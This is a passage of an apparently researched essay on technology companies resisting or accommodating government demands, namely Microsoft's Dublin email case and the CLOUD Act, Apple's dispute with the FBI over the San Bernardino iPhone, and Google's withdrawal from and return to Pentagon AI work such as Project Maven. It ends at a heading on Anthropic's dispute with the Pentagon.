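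The government won on its original demand, obtaining a warrant for the emails, and more importantly it gained a general power to reach data that American companies hold abroad. Microsoft still kept the emails from investigators for more than four years, a much longer delay than Yahoo's. Like Microsoft's customers, the public had an interest in the case, and the delay harmed that interest if the emails contained good evidence against a drug trafficker.

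Microsoft also needed relief from conflicting laws, because one government can order a company that operates in dozens of countries to disclose an email while another forbids it. The Act's executive agreements promised to reduce such conflicts. The Act also gave providers a right to notify foreign governments, while Yahoo had nothing comparable in 2008. Even when a secrecy order is in force, a provider can tell a qualifying foreign government that an American warrant seeks the communications of one of its nationals or residents.

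The outcome is best described as a settlement between the government and Microsoft. The government gained the power it wanted, and Microsoft gained more predictable rules. The customer gained nothing, and foreign users lost the protection that Microsoft had won for them in 2016. There is a respectable argument for having Congress end the dispute, because both Lynch and Carney had said that it should decide how far the law reached. But Microsoft actively supported the new law, which took away its foreign customers' strongest defence against American warrants. This suggests that legal certainty mattered more to the company than keeping their emails out of the government's reach.

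### What Microsoft can promise Europe

Many European governments and businesses still kept their data with Microsoft, and the company tried to reassure them. By 2025 it offered a product called Sovereign Public Cloud. BornCity's *Sovereign EU cloud debacle*, a critical blog post, lists Microsoft's promises that data would stay in Europe under European law, that European staff would control access to it, and that customers would have full control of its encryption.

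The CLOUD Act makes the first of these promises much less valuable, because its reach depends on whether an American company controls the data. On 10 June 2025 a French Senate inquiry into public procurement questioned two Microsoft France executives under oath. According to heise online's *Not sovereign*, senators asked whether Microsoft could guarantee that it would never give the US government data it received through UGAP, the central purchasing body for French schools, town halls and local administrations. Anton Carniaux, the subsidiary's legal director, said it could not. ActuIA's *Sensitive data and Cloud Act* quotes the testimony as "If we are compelled, we provide the data".

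Techzine's *As expected, Microsoft cannot guarantee data sovereignty in the EU* reports that Carniaux and his colleague also repeated that Microsoft would challenge American demands for European data. The two statements are compatible and together describe what the company did between 2013 and 2018. Microsoft will go to court, and if it loses it will comply. The admission deserves more weight than the company's marketing because it could only hurt sales in Europe.

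Encryption offers stronger protection. If only the customer holds the keys, Microsoft can hand over only scrambled data, whether or not it is willing to fight. But many services can't work this way, because a provider often needs data to be readable in order to search it, filter it or run software on it.

For some customers, losing a service would be worse than having their data read. That risk became concrete at the International Criminal Court in The Hague after President Trump ordered sanctions on its chief prosecutor, Karim Khan, on 6 February 2025. In the order, he accused the court of acting illegally against the United States and Israel, neither of which is a member. In May the Associated Press reported, citing court staff, that Microsoft had cancelled Khan's email address and that he had moved to a Swiss provider (Quell, 2025, *Trump's sanctions on ICC prosecutor have halted tribunal's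 work*). Microsoft did not respond to the reporter's request for comment.

Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, later disputed the story, saying that the company had neither ended nor suspended its services to the court, according to heise online's *Microsoft denies mail blockade at the International Criminal Court*. Techzine's *Microsoft denies having suspended any services to ICC* adds that Microsoft stayed in contact with the court while Khan's account was being disconnected. Smith's denial doesn't fully contradict the staff's account, since a company can keep serving an institution after one official has lost his mailbox.

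Who made the decision is still disputed. *Microsoft asks UK Parliament to correct US sanction evidence*, a summary on the news aggregator Briefly, reports that Microsoft apologised to a British parliamentary committee for an inaccuracy in its evidence about the affair. The company maintained that the court had decided which users kept their access. No independent finding has settled this. Meanwhile, the United States extended its sanctions to several of the court's judges, according to *Life under sanctions*, a 2026 article on the justice news site JusticeInfo.

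If Microsoft's version is right, the court removed its own prosecutor's account, and the company never had to choose between obeying the sanctions and challenging them. But if the staff were right, Microsoft cut off a foreign official as its home government wanted, without fighting a public lawsuit as it had over a suspected drug trafficker's emails.

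## Apple and the FBI's demand to unlock an iPhone

In 2016 Apple maintained that it had no way into the phone the FBI wanted to search, and that a court was ordering it to build one. Microsoft, by contrast, could retrieve its customer's emails from Dublin whenever it chose. The Apple dispute was more about how much work a judge can make a company do than about what the company must hand over.

On 2 December 2015 Syed Rizwan Farook and his wife, Tashfeen Malik, shot dead 14 people and injured 22 others in San Bernardino, California. Both died in a shoot-out with police later that day. A Facebook page linked to Malik had carried a pledge of allegiance to the leader of the Islamic State, and investigators wanted to know whom the couple had contacted and where they had travelled. On 3 December, under a search warrant, they seized an iPhone 5c that Farook had used. His employer, the county health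 department, owned the phone and consented to the search, and Farook had signed a policy that allowed it. Apple did not dispute that the FBI was entitled to read whatever was on the phone.

### How the phone kept investigators out

*Government's Ex Parte Application for Order Compelling Apple Inc. to Assist Agents* (U.S. Attorney's Office, 2016) described the technical problem. The iPhone could decrypt its files only by combining the user's numeric passcode with a 256-bit key fused into the phone during manufacture. Because the key was part of the hardware, investigators had to test their guesses on the phone itself. A four-digit passcode has only 10,000 possible values, so a computer would soon find it if the phone accepted unlimited guesses.

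Apple had designed the phone to prevent repeated guessing of the passcode. If the user had turned on an erase setting, ten wrong guesses would destroy the material needed for decryption, making the contents permanently unreadable. Nobody could tell from the outside whether the setting was on, but it was on when the county issued the phone and still on in the most recent online backup. The phone also imposed increasing delays after wrong guesses, up to an hour after the ninth, and agents had to type each guess by hand.

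The FBI could not write its own software to remove these obstacles. An iPhone checks for Apple's cryptographic signature before it runs any software, and only Apple can produce that signature.

Prosecutors asked for help from the court on 16 February 2016, and Magistrate Judge Sheri Pym granted it the same day without hearing from Apple. The U.S. District Court for the Central District of California's *Order Compelling Apple, Inc. to Assist Agents in Search* required "reasonable technical assistance" that would do three things:

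1. bypass or disable the erase setting, whether or not it was on;
2. let the FBI submit passcodes electronically;
3. stop the phone's software from adding delays between guesses.

The order left the encryption intact, and the FBI would still have had to find the passcode. Pym suggested that Apple write a signed file that would run in the phone's temporary memory, leave the stored data unchanged and work only on the phone with Farook's identifier. Apple could load the file at its own premises and give agents remote access, so it would not have to hand over the software. Apple could also propose another method and tell the government its reasonable costs. It had five business days to ask the court for relief.

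Both sides took their case to the public. According to EPIC's *Apple v. FBI*, a summary by a privacy group that supported Apple, the FBI moved to unseal the papers and alerted the press. Apple's chief executive, Tim Cook, published a letter to customers warning of a "dangerous precedent". Opinion polls produced conflicting results. The Pew Research Center found that 51 per cent of Americans thought Apple should unlock the phone and 38 per cent thought it should not. A Reuters/Ipsos poll the same month found 46 per cent agreeing with Apple's position and 35 per cent disagreeing. The wording of the questions probably explains much of the difference, but either way Apple risked angering a large part of its home market.

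### The All Writs Act

No statute specifically required a phone maker to help open a locked phone, so prosecutors relied on the All Writs Act of 1789. It lets federal courts issue writs, or formal commands, that are "necessary or appropriate" for exercising the authority they already have, as long as the writs fit established legal practice.

In *United States v. New York Telephone* (1977), the Supreme Court applied the Act to a telephone company that had refused to help the FBI install pen registers, devices that record the numbers a phone dials. The Court upheld the order after weighing how closely the company was connected to the investigation, how burdensome the work would be, and whether the government needed its help. Apple and the Justice Department disagreed about all three.

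Apple argued that it was less connected to the case than the telephone company had been to its own, because that company's lines had been carrying a continuing crime. Apple neither owned nor possessed Farook's phone, and the crime was over. The U.S. Attorney's Office answered in its *Government's Reply in Support of Motion to Compel* (2016) that Apple kept a connection to its phones after selling them. It licensed the operating system rather than selling it, decided what software the phone would run, and had backed up some of Farook's data as recently as October 2015. Apple had also designed the barriers that stopped the FBI. This was a good reply to the claim that Apple was a bystander, although it would apply equally to almost any company that updates its products over the internet.

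The burden looked small if measured in labour. Apple estimated that six to ten employees would need two to four weeks. Prosecutors compared that with Apple's workforce of more than 100,000 and offered to pay reasonable costs. They also cited *Mountain Bell*, a 1980 appeals court decision that upheld an order requiring a telephone company to program 12 computers to trace calls. In its reply brief, Apple (2016) called the comparison misleading because a technician in that case had used a teletypewriter to operate the telephone company's existing tracing system.

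Apple's more serious complaint was that its engineers would have to build software, which it called GovtOS, to defeat its own security. The 1977 decision had noted that pen registers were not "offensive" to the telephone company, which used them itself to detect fraud. Apple argued that GovtOS was offensive to it, and that no court had ever ordered a company to create such a thing. Prosecutors replied that writing software in general was hardly offensive to Apple. If judges had accepted Apple's reading, a company's settled principles could have counted as part of the legal burden.

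### One phone or every phone

The government insisted that its demand covered only one phone. It argued that even if thieves stole the software, it would not work on another device, because changing the device identifier in the code would invalidate Apple's signature. It also argued that Apple could protect the software because the company already protected its source code and signing key, which were far more valuable.

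Apple's engineer Erik Neuenschwander did not think the restriction to one phone would last. Apple writes the same operating system for every phone of a given model and adds a signature for the individual phone when it installs the software. Once GovtOS existed, he said, adapting it to another phone would probably take minutes. A thief with only the file would still lack the Apple signature needed to run it on another phone. But Apple could easily sign another copy, so it would find it much harder to argue that the next court order was too burdensome.

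More orders would have followed. James Comey, the FBI director, told Congress that he would "of course" go back to court for help with other phones, and a prosecutor at the same hearing mentioned thousands of them. Each new use of the unlocking software would also have increased the chance of a leak. Prosecutors answered that in 1977 the Supreme Court had considered only the order before it, even though it knew the telephone company would face similar ones. Their argument followed the precedent, but it left nobody responsible for weighing the combined effect of the orders.

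MacRumors' *Apple Files Official Motion to Vacate Court Order* (2016) also quotes Apple's prediction that foreign governments would soon demand the same tool. Prosecutors called such demands an inevitable result of Apple's choice to sell phones abroad. They argued that an American judge should not refuse a lawful search because another country might imitate it without similar safeguards. But a company that has said it cannot open its phones is in a weaker position with other governments once it has opened one.

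Government lawyers also offered a commercial explanation for Apple's resistance. Apple had told customers on its website that, unlike its competitors, it could not bypass their passcodes and so could not answer warrants for data on phones running its newer software. The company replied that it had produced about 1,793 advertisements worldwide since introducing the relevant encryption in 2014, and that none had promoted an ability to block the police. That reply did not address the statement on its website, but a feature that protects customers from thieves can also help sales.

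Prosecutors hinted at a harsher alternative, in which Apple could spare its engineers the work by handing over its source code and signing key. In support, they cited Lavabit's punishment for withholding its encryption keys. With the signing key, the government could have made iPhones accept its own software without asking Apple each time. Apple called the security implications catastrophic.

### What Congress had left undecided

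Apple thought Congress had already refused to grant the power that prosecutors wanted. The Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act of 1994 (CALEA) requires telephone carriers to build their networks so that police can carry out wiretaps. It also states that it does not authorise law enforcement agencies to require "any specific design" of equipment or services. Carriers need not decrypt a customer's communications unless they supplied the encryption and hold the information needed to undo it. Louis Freeh, then the FBI's director, said "that is my problem" when a senator asked in 1994 about messages that carriers could not decrypt.

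The Obama administration had considered asking Congress to extend CALEA but dropped the idea. In August 2015 Robert Litt, the intelligence agencies' top lawyer, wrote in an email to colleagues that the mood in Congress was hostile but could change after a terrorist attack in which encryption had hindered the police. Apple used the email to suggest that the government was asking a court for a power it could not get from Congress.

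The government replied that CALEA limited only the powers it had granted, and that it dealt mainly with live interception by carriers, whereas the FBI wanted data stored on a phone. The government also argued that little could be inferred from a bill that Congress had never voted on, because some members might have thought courts already had the power. Prosecutors cited a 1966 case in which the Supreme Court had refused to narrow the All Writs Act on the basis of failed bills.

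The government probably had the better argument on the narrow wording of CALEA. Apple's case was stronger on who should decide. If courts could order any help that advanced their work unless Congress had forbidden it, Apple asked, what would stop a judge from forcing a drug company to make poison for executions? Prosecutors trusted the three-part test and judges' good sense to exclude extreme cases. They also used the democratic argument against Apple, saying that elected representatives and courts should balance privacy against safety, and that the rule of law did not give that power to "a single corporation, no matter how successful".

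Apple also had two fallback constitutional claims, which Courthouse News summarises as a free-speech objection to being forced to write code and a claim that the order denied it due process. Apple cited decisions that treat computer code as speech, and argued that the order would make it express a view it rejected. Prosecutors replied that courts compel speech whenever they summon a witness, that code removing a limit on passcode guesses is mainly functional, and that nobody outside Apple would read it. On due process, Apple objected to being conscripted by the government when it had so little connection to the crime. Prosecutors answered that Apple was receiving a full hearing before any penalty, and that no precedent gave a business a right not to write software.

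### Apple's earlier help and the New York ruling

For years Apple had extracted data from older locked iPhones when judges ordered it to, without objecting or asking for payment. Earlier versions of the operating system let Apple reach some files without the passcode. Its lawyers had acknowledged that the law on such orders seemed fairly settled.

Apple's legal position changed after a judge raised doubts about a government request for its help. On 8 October 2015, in a separate case in Brooklyn, the government applied for an order requiring Apple's assistance with a phone that belonged to a suspect in a drug investigation and ran an older operating system (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *In re Order Requiring Apple Inc. to Assist*). Before deciding, Magistrate Judge James Orenstein questioned whether the All Writs Act allowed the order and invited Apple's views. Apple (2015) then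 agreed with his preliminary conclusion that the government wanted "authority that Congress chose not to confer".

Orenstein ruled for Apple in the Brooklyn case on 29 February 2016, while the California case was pending. He held that courts could not use the Act to take powers that Congress had declined to grant, since that would let judges legislate. He also rejected the government's suggestion that Apple was objecting for the sake of public relations rather than conscience. He appeared to be the first judge to doubt this use of the Act for iPhone warrants. Prosecutors asked a district judge to review the decision and pointed out that it did not bind Pym. But the ruling was awkward for them because Orenstein had refused to order work that Apple already knew how to do, a much smaller request than writing GovtOS. The government dropped the Brooklyn case in April after someone gave it the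 passcode.

### A third party opens the phone

In California, the hearing was due on 22 March. Apple had argued that the FBI could not show it needed help, because other government agencies might have been able to open the phone. It also blamed the FBI because investigators had changed the password to Farook's iCloud account soon after the shooting, which prevented the phone from making a new online backup. The government replied that the phone had been off when agents found it and would not have backed itself up until someone entered the passcode. Some data, such as records of recent keystrokes, existed only on the phone anyway. Prosecutors denied that the law required them to ask every federal agency first and insisted that the FBI could not open the phone without Apple.

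On 21 March, the government asked for a delay because an outside party might have a way to unlock the phone. On 28 March, it told the court that the method had worked (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *In re Search of an Apple iPhone*). The next day, Judge Pym cancelled her original order and denied both sides' motions as moot (U.S. District Court for the Central District of California, *Order Vacating February 16, 2016 Order*, 2016). She never ruled on Apple's objections, so the case set no precedent.

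*Statement of United States Attorney Eileen M. Decker* (2016) attributed the withdrawal "solely" to the third party's help. In March 2018, the Justice Department's inspector general reported on whether the FBI had told the truth about its abilities. He found no evidence that the FBI could open the phone when Comey testified and prosecutors first went to court. But the unit handling the phone had not properly consulted another FBI unit with access to outside specialists. The second unit began asking its contractors only shortly before the court application, and one of them had already done about 90 per cent of the work on a suitable technique.

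The inspector general also described an official who was frustrated that the new technique had ended the case against Apple. A senior colleague had worried that some staff preferred a court victory to a technical solution. None of this proves that the FBI staged the dispute, and the phone may have held evidence about a mass murder. But the government had not thoroughly searched for an alternative when it told a judge that Apple's help was necessary. Apple gained time and avoided building GovtOS, but the government still searched the phone.

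### Locked phones and readable backups

The San Bernardino dispute partly repeated itself after a Saudi air force trainee killed three people at a naval base in Pensacola, Florida, in December 2019. In January 2020 Attorney General William Barr publicly asked Apple to help open the gunman's two iPhones. Apple supplied account data and backups but declined to create a way around the encryption. In May the FBI announced that it had got into the phones on its own and found evidence of the gunman's contacts with al-Qaeda. Officials complained, with some justification, that the months-long delay had given his associates time to disappear. Apple could again point out that the government had managed without its help.

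A company is safest from a court order when it has nothing useful to provide, and Apple has moved in that direction since 2014 by not holding users' passcodes and keys. The San Bernardino phone showed how hard it is to do this completely. Apple could not read Farook's files, but like any company that can update a product after selling it, it retained some power over the phone. It could still sign software that would weaken the phone's defences, so a judge had something to demand.

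Online backups were a larger gap, because Apple held the keys to most of them and gave investigators the contents when presented with a warrant, as it had with Farook's older backups. Reuters reported in January 2020 that Apple had planned to encrypt backups so that it could not read them, but dropped the plan after the FBI objected. Reuters could not establish exactly why Apple dropped it. If the report is right, the FBI achieved more through private persuasion than through the lawsuit. In December 2022 Apple introduced the stronger encryption as an option called Advanced Data Protection. Customers must turn it on themselves, so the government can still obtain many people's backups from Apple.

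Britain challenged that option most directly. The Washington Post reported in February 2025 that the British government had secretly ordered Apple to provide access to encrypted backups, including those of users in other countries. British officials wanted to still be able to investigate terrorism and child abuse with a warrant, an aim much like the FBI's in 2016. Apple stopped offering Advanced Data Protection in Britain and challenged the order before a tribunal. This let it avoid building a worldwide back door, but its British customers lost the protection.

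This time the American government took Apple's side. Tulsi Gabbard, the director of national intelligence, objected that the order could expose Americans' data and asked lawyers to examine whether it violated Britain's agreement with the United States under the CLOUD Act. In August 2025 she announced that Britain had agreed to withdraw the order. British newspapers reported in October that ministers had issued a new one covering only British users. Apple's resistance to Britain is poor evidence of how it would respond to the same demand from the American government, because that government was helping it to refuse.

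### China and ICEBlock

Apple's conduct in China was already an issue in 2016. American prosecutors noted that China had asked for information about more than 4,000 iPhones in the first half of 2015 and that Apple had produced data 74 per cent of the time. They also cited reports that Apple had moved Chinese users' iCloud data onto state-owned servers. Apple denied making special accommodations and said it had never built a back door for any government. Answering a legal request for existing data is different from writing software to defeat a phone's security, so the figures do not show that Apple gave China what it refused the FBI.

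Apple's later record in China is harder to defend. In 2018 Apple transferred mainland Chinese users' iCloud accounts to a company owned by the Guizhou provincial government and began storing the encryption keys in China. Apple had already removed many apps that let people evade Chinese censorship. In October 2019, after criticism in Chinese state media, it removed HKmap.live, which protesters in Hong Kong used to track the police. Apple said people had used the app to ambush officers.

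Apple gave a similar reason six years later for removing ICEBlock, an American app that let users report sightings of immigration agents nearby. On 2 October 2025, Attorney General Pam Bondi announced that the Justice Department had asked Apple to take the app down and that Apple had done so. She argued that the app put agents in danger, a concern that carried more weight after a gunman fired on an immigration office in Dallas that September. The app's developer, Joshua Aaron, said that sharing what people could see in public was protected speech. In December he sued Bondi and other officials, claiming that they had unlawfully pressured Apple.

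Apple had a freer choice over ICEBlock than over Farook's phone, because Bondi had made a request and no judge had ordered Apple to comply. Apple did not ask for a court order, as Yahoo and Qwest had, or publish a letter to its customers. The removal depended on Apple's control over iPhone software, which prosecutors had emphasised in 2016. iPhones ordinarily run only software that Apple has approved. This lets the company keep out malicious programs, but it also means that a government that wants to stop people from installing an app has to persuade only Apple.

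## Google's withdrawal from Project Maven and its return to military work

Google voluntarily agreed in 2017 to analyse drone footage for the US military, and its managers hoped for much more such work. It gave up the contract in 2018 because its employees objected. Lawyers and executives had led the resistance at Microsoft and Apple, but at Google the employees who objected had to persuade the executives.

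### Drone footage and Google's part in analysing it

In 2017 American drones were recording far more video than the military's analysts could watch. On 26 April Robert Work, the deputy defense secretary, created a small team called Project Maven to automate some of the analysis. In his founding memo, the Department of Defense's *Establishment of an Algorithmic Warfare Cross-Functional Team (Project Maven)* (2017), he told the team to start with video from the campaign against Islamic State.

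The team used computer vision. People label the vehicles, buildings and other objects in many images. An algorithm learns from those examples to find similar objects in new footage, and an analyst checks the results. Colonel Drew Cukor, who ran the team, explained the plan in the Department of Defense's *Project Maven to Deploy Computer Algorithms to War Zone by Year's End*. The software would begin with 38 classes of object, and he hoped it would let one analyst do the work of two or three. He said AI would not be selecting targets "any time soon".

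Cukor believed the military could build such a system only with commercial partners, because companies and universities had the best computer vision. The Pentagon also had a humanitarian argument. Analysts who miss something in a video can endanger civilians as well as soldiers, so refusing to help the analysts was not clearly more humane.

Google said it supplied programming tools from TensorFlow, its machine-learning software, to help identify objects in unclassified data, according to BloombergQuint's *Google AI Used by Pentagon Drone Project in Rare Test*. The company called the work "non-offensive". But The Intercept's *Leaked Emails Show Google Expected Lucrative Military Drone AI Work to Grow* (2018) describes a closer collaboration. In October 2017 Google staff visited an air force base to meet the analysts who would start testing their product the following June. They were improving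 its interface with the military and considering harder tasks than detecting and classifying objects.

The contract's value is disputed. Diane Greene, Google's cloud chief, told employees that it was "only" $9 million. In an internal email from September 2017, Aileen Black of the defence sales team put the whole deal at $25–30 million, with $15 million going to Google over 18 months. She expected spending to reach $250 million a year as the programme grew. The Intercept took the $250 million as Google's future revenue, though Black's wording could refer to the programme's total budget. Greene may have been counting only part of the deal, but her figure gave employees little idea of what the company hoped to gain. Black linked Maven to the Pentagon's planned move to cloud computing, which was to include a ten-year, $10 billion contract. She called the Pentagon's help in speeding up Google's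 security certification "priceless".

Google kept its role quiet by working through another contractor, ECS Federal, under terms that barred either side from issuing a press release without the other's consent. Fei-Fei Li, the cloud division's chief scientist, warned colleagues what might happen if the media decided Google was "secretly building AI weapons".

### How employees ended the contract

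Gizmodo and The Intercept revealed the contract in March 2018. Employees then wrote to chief executive Sundar Pichai that Google "should not be in the business of war", and asked him to cancel Maven and promise that neither Google nor its contractors would ever build warfare technology. The letter had more than 3,100 signatures when The New York Times reported on it, and nearly 4,000 by May, when Gizmodo (2018) reported the first resignations. About a dozen people resigned. More than 90 academics backed the protest in an open letter, according to Stanford CIS's *Google Employees Resign in Protest Against Pentagon Contract*.

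The employees made both moral and commercial arguments. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Over 4000 Google employees oppose development of machine-learning software* quotes them as writing that Google could not "outsource the moral responsibility" for its technology to third parties. They also warned that Maven would damage Google's brand and make it harder to hire. The commercial argument mattered to managers whatever they thought of drone warfare, because Google was competing with other wealthy companies for a small number of AI specialists.

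On 1 June Greene told her staff that Google would not renew the contract. According to Engadget's *Google reportedly won’t renew its controversial military AI contract* (2018), three people at the meeting said she called the backlash bad for the company and said Google had pursued the deal when it was actively seeking military work. Neither remark suggests that managers had come to think Maven was wrong. Google would keep working on the project until the contract ended in March 2019, and The Intercept (2018) reported that the company had not ruled out other military AI contracts.

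Six days later Google published a set of AI principles with a list of applications it would not pursue. *AI at Google* ruled out weapons and other technologies whose main purpose or use was to cause or "directly facilitate injury to people", as well as technology for "surveillance violating internationally accepted norms". Google said it would continue to work with the military on cybersecurity, training, recruitment, veterans' healthcare, and search and rescue.

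The principles fell well short of the ban on warfare technology that employees had wanted, and they may not have prohibited Maven itself. Google alone decided what they meant, so managers could have argued that the principal purpose of labelling objects in video was to help analysts, even if commanders later used the results to choose targets. The surveillance pledge was even vaguer, because governments have few agreed norms for spying from the air.

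The principles did affect at least one larger deal. In October 2018 Google dropped out of the competition for the $10 billion cloud contract, saying it could not be sure the work would be consistent with them. It also said it lacked the government certifications for parts of the contract, so its principles may have cost it less than the full $10 billion. Leaving Maven cost Google less, since its share of the project was worth about $10 million a year. Its parent company, Alphabet, had taken in more than $110 billion in 2017.

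### The argument about China

Several prominent Americans accused Google of abandoning its own country's defence while helping China. Google had opened an AI research centre in Beijing in December 2017. In August 2018, two months after Google gave up Maven, The Intercept revealed that the company was developing a censored search engine for China, known internally as Dragonfly. General Joseph Dunford, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, told senators in March 2019 that Google's work in China indirectly benefited the Chinese military. President Trump made a similar accusation on Twitter two days later. That July the investor Peter Thiel called Google's behaviour "seemingly treasonous".

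The critics had a reasonable argument. Google had grown rich under the protection of American law and American armed forces. Chinese companies could not openly refuse their government, so if the best American companies refused theirs, the United States would fall behind in a technology that both countries' militaries wanted. Research done in Beijing could also reach the Chinese military through universities and state-linked companies, even if Google never dealt with that military directly.

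Google replied that it did not work with the Chinese military and did work with the Pentagon in several areas. After meeting Pichai in late March, Trump said Pichai was totally committed to the American military. In July Treasury Secretary Steven Mnuchin said he and the president had looked into Google's work in China and found nothing that worried them. Thiel had a financial interest in the matter, since he had co-founded Palantir, a data-analysis company that sells software to the military.

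Dunford's claim about indirect benefit is hard to refute, but it proves little, because Google published much of its AI research for anyone to read, including the Pentagon. Dragonfly is more damaging to Google's reputation for principle, because managers were preparing to help a foreign government censor its citizens in the same year that they adopted ethical rules for AI. Employees were more consistent than their managers, and about 1,400 of them signed a letter protesting against Dragonfly. Google told Congress in July 2019 that it had ended the project.

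### Maven without Google

In March 2019 The Intercept (2019) published an email in which Kent Walker, Google's head of global affairs, told employees that another technology company, which he did not name, would take over the work and run some of it on Google's ordinary cloud servers. Google's internal ethics reviewers had approved the arrangement. Google would no longer build Maven's image recognition, but it would still rent out computers for the project. That is a real difference, but the arrangement does not fit easily with the employees' objection to outsourcing moral responsibility.

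The Pentagon had other suppliers from the start. Amazon had competed for the original contract and, according to Google's internal emails, was already running some Maven workloads in 2017. Forbes reported in 2021 that Amazon and Microsoft had won about $50 million of related work after Google left. Palantir joined soon after Google's withdrawal and became the project's main industry partner, according to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS.

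Palantir's Maven Smart System does much more than the software Google worked on. It combines drone video, satellite images, radar, intercepted signals and documents on one map, and marks possible targets with a yellow box. An officer can select a target, compare nearby aircraft or weapons by distance, fuel and time to strike, order the attack and watch the result. The system also includes large language models, and it was still using Anthropic's Claude after the company fell out with the Pentagon in early 2026. People still approve the targets, as Cukor had promised, but the Google employees who feared in 2018 that labelling drone footage would lead to targeting were right.

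The Pentagon's spending on the system grew quickly:

- In May 2024 Palantir won a five-year contract worth up to $480 million. Albon (2024), in *Palantir wins contract to expand access to Project Maven AI tools*, reported that it would serve thousands of users at five combatant commands, the headquarters that run American operations.
- That September the army added $99.8 million to open the system to every branch of the military, according to GovCon Wire's *Palantir Receives $100M Army Contract for Maven Smart System Expansion* (2024).
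- In May 2025 the Pentagon raised the limit on the first contract by $795 million, to nearly $1.3 billion through 2029. DefenseScoop's *‘Growing demand’ sparks DOD to raise Palantir’s Maven contract* (2025) also reported that NATO had bought a version.
- In March 2026 Steve Feinberg, the deputy defense secretary, ordered officials to make the system a permanent programme with its own budget line. It was by then in use at every combatant command, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026).

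Spread over five years, the higher limit comes to about $255 million a year, almost exactly what Black had predicted in 2017. The comparison is rough, because the Pentagon does not have to spend up to the limit and is buying a broader product, but it gives some idea of how much business Google gave up.

The number of users rose even faster, from more than 20,000 in May 2025 to about 50,000 in January 2026. By September it was over 100,000, according to a senior Pentagon official cited in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026). *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide* (Terrill, 2026) reports that a new licence opened the system to the whole Marine Corps, including reserves, on 1 October. Much of the growth came during the 2026 war with Iran. The Pentagon's chief AI officer credited Maven with helping the military strike 13,000 targets in 38 days.

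CSIS cites an earlier assessment in which about 20 soldiers using the system performed as well as a targeting team of more than 2,000 did in the Iraq war. These figures measure how much faster the military can now attack but not how often it chose the right targets, and choosing targets more accurately was one reason it wanted better video analysis.

It is harder to say whether Google's departure slowed Maven. According to an early account in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, the project had sent its first tools to the campaign against Islamic State before Google's were due for testing. Losing one of the world's leading AI companies must have caused some disruption, but the Pentagon found replacements and eventually got a far more powerful system.

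### Google's return

Google never stopped working with the Pentagon, and it soon sought bigger contracts. In December 2022 Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle won places on a cloud contract worth up to $9 billion, which replaced the one Google had declined to bid for in 2018. Google's Gemini AI models later became available to three million Pentagon personnel on unclassified systems. Cloud contracts are harder for employees to oppose than Maven was, because the same servers can store payroll records or help plan an air strike.

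Employees continued to object, with less success. Fortune (2020) reported that in June 2020 they asked Pichai to stop selling technology to the police, and Google refused. In May 2024 about 200 people at Google DeepMind, the company's main AI laboratory, signed a letter urging Google to drop its military contracts. They made up about 5 per cent of the laboratory's staff, according to GZERO Media's *Deep conflict at DeepMind*.

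Google responded more harshly to a protest over Project Nimbus, a $1.2 billion contract under which it and Amazon provide cloud services to the Israeli government. On 16 April 2024 employees occupied parts of Google's offices in New York and Sunnyvale, California, including the office of the head of its cloud business. Police arrested nine people. Google dismissed 28 employees the next day and, by the organisers' count, about 50 in all. It said each had taken part in disrupting work, while the organisers said some were only bystanders. Pichai told staff that the office was not a place to "fight over disruptive issues or debate politics".

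Most employers would discipline people for occupying an executive's office, so the dismissals do not prove that Google would have punished employees for signing a petition, though they did make protest riskier. Nimbus also differs from Maven because the customer was a foreign government, so it is weak evidence of how Google would answer a demand from Washington. It is much better evidence of whether employees could still make the company give up a contract.

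On 4 February 2025 Google removed its list of forbidden applications, including the weapons and surveillance pledges. *Google drops pledge not to use AI for weapons or surveillance* (Tiku and De Vynck, 2025) reports that the list was still on the company's website on 30 January. The new version promised "appropriate human oversight, due diligence, and feedback mechanisms" (quoted in SiliconANGLE, *Google quietly changes stance on using AI for weapons or surveillance*, 2025), a standard that a company can meet while still building weapons.

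Google's *Responsible AI*, the blog post announcing the change, justified it by citing the "global competition taking place for AI leadership". It argued that democracies should lead the development of AI and that companies and governments that share democratic values should work together. Google's critics had made a similar argument in 2019, and it had become more persuasive since Russia invaded Ukraine and Chinese AI improved. The argument supports working with democratic armed forces in general, but it does not explain why Google needed to drop its pledge against surveillance that breaks international norms. EPIC's *Google Rolls Back Responsible AI Principles* (2025) criticised the new language as vague enough to permit military weapons and surveillance.

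Politics may also have influenced the timing. Fortune's *Google axes its promise not to use AI for weapons or surveillance* (2025) noted that Pichai had attended President Trump's inauguration two weeks earlier. But Google had been rebuilding its military business under President Biden, and there is no public evidence that any official asked it to change the principles.

### Why employees lost their influence

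In 2018 Google feared losing people it could not easily replace. Nolan (2026), in *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts*, interviewed current and former employees who thought workers had largely lost this leverage. One was Laura Nolan, who shares the reporter's surname and had resigned over Maven. She blamed layoffs across the industry and companies' hopes that AI might replace engineers. She also said Google had learned from the Maven protest and closed the internal social network and many of the internal mailing lists that employees had used to organise. She had left by then, so she may not have seen all of this herself, but an anonymous DeepMind researcher agreed that organising had become harder.

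Competition had also changed managers' calculations. By 2026 most of Google's rivals had accepted the Pentagon's terms, so an employee who resigned on principle had fewer places to go. Managers could point to Anthropic, which had refused the terms and was fighting the government in court, as an example of what might follow a refusal. Giving up Maven in 2018 had brought Google only angry speeches and the loss of a small contract.

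In April 2026 more than 580 employees, including over 20 directors and vice-presidents, signed a letter asking Pichai to refuse classified military work, according to The Next Web's *Google’s AI researchers told management to refuse classified military work*. A day later Google confirmed that it had agreed to let the Pentagon use Gemini on classified networks for "any lawful government purpose", The Next Web reported. The letter eventually gathered about a thousand signatures, a quarter as many as the Maven petition, although the company had roughly doubled in size since then. The DeepMind researcher said that many colleagues did not know about the agreement because Google had never clearly told them about the negotiations.

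## How Anthropic and the Pentagon fell out over usage limits

Two months before Google agreed to let the Pentagon use Gemini for "any lawful government purpose", Anthropic refused similar terms for Claude. The company had worked hard to win the Pentagon's business.

### How Claude entered military service

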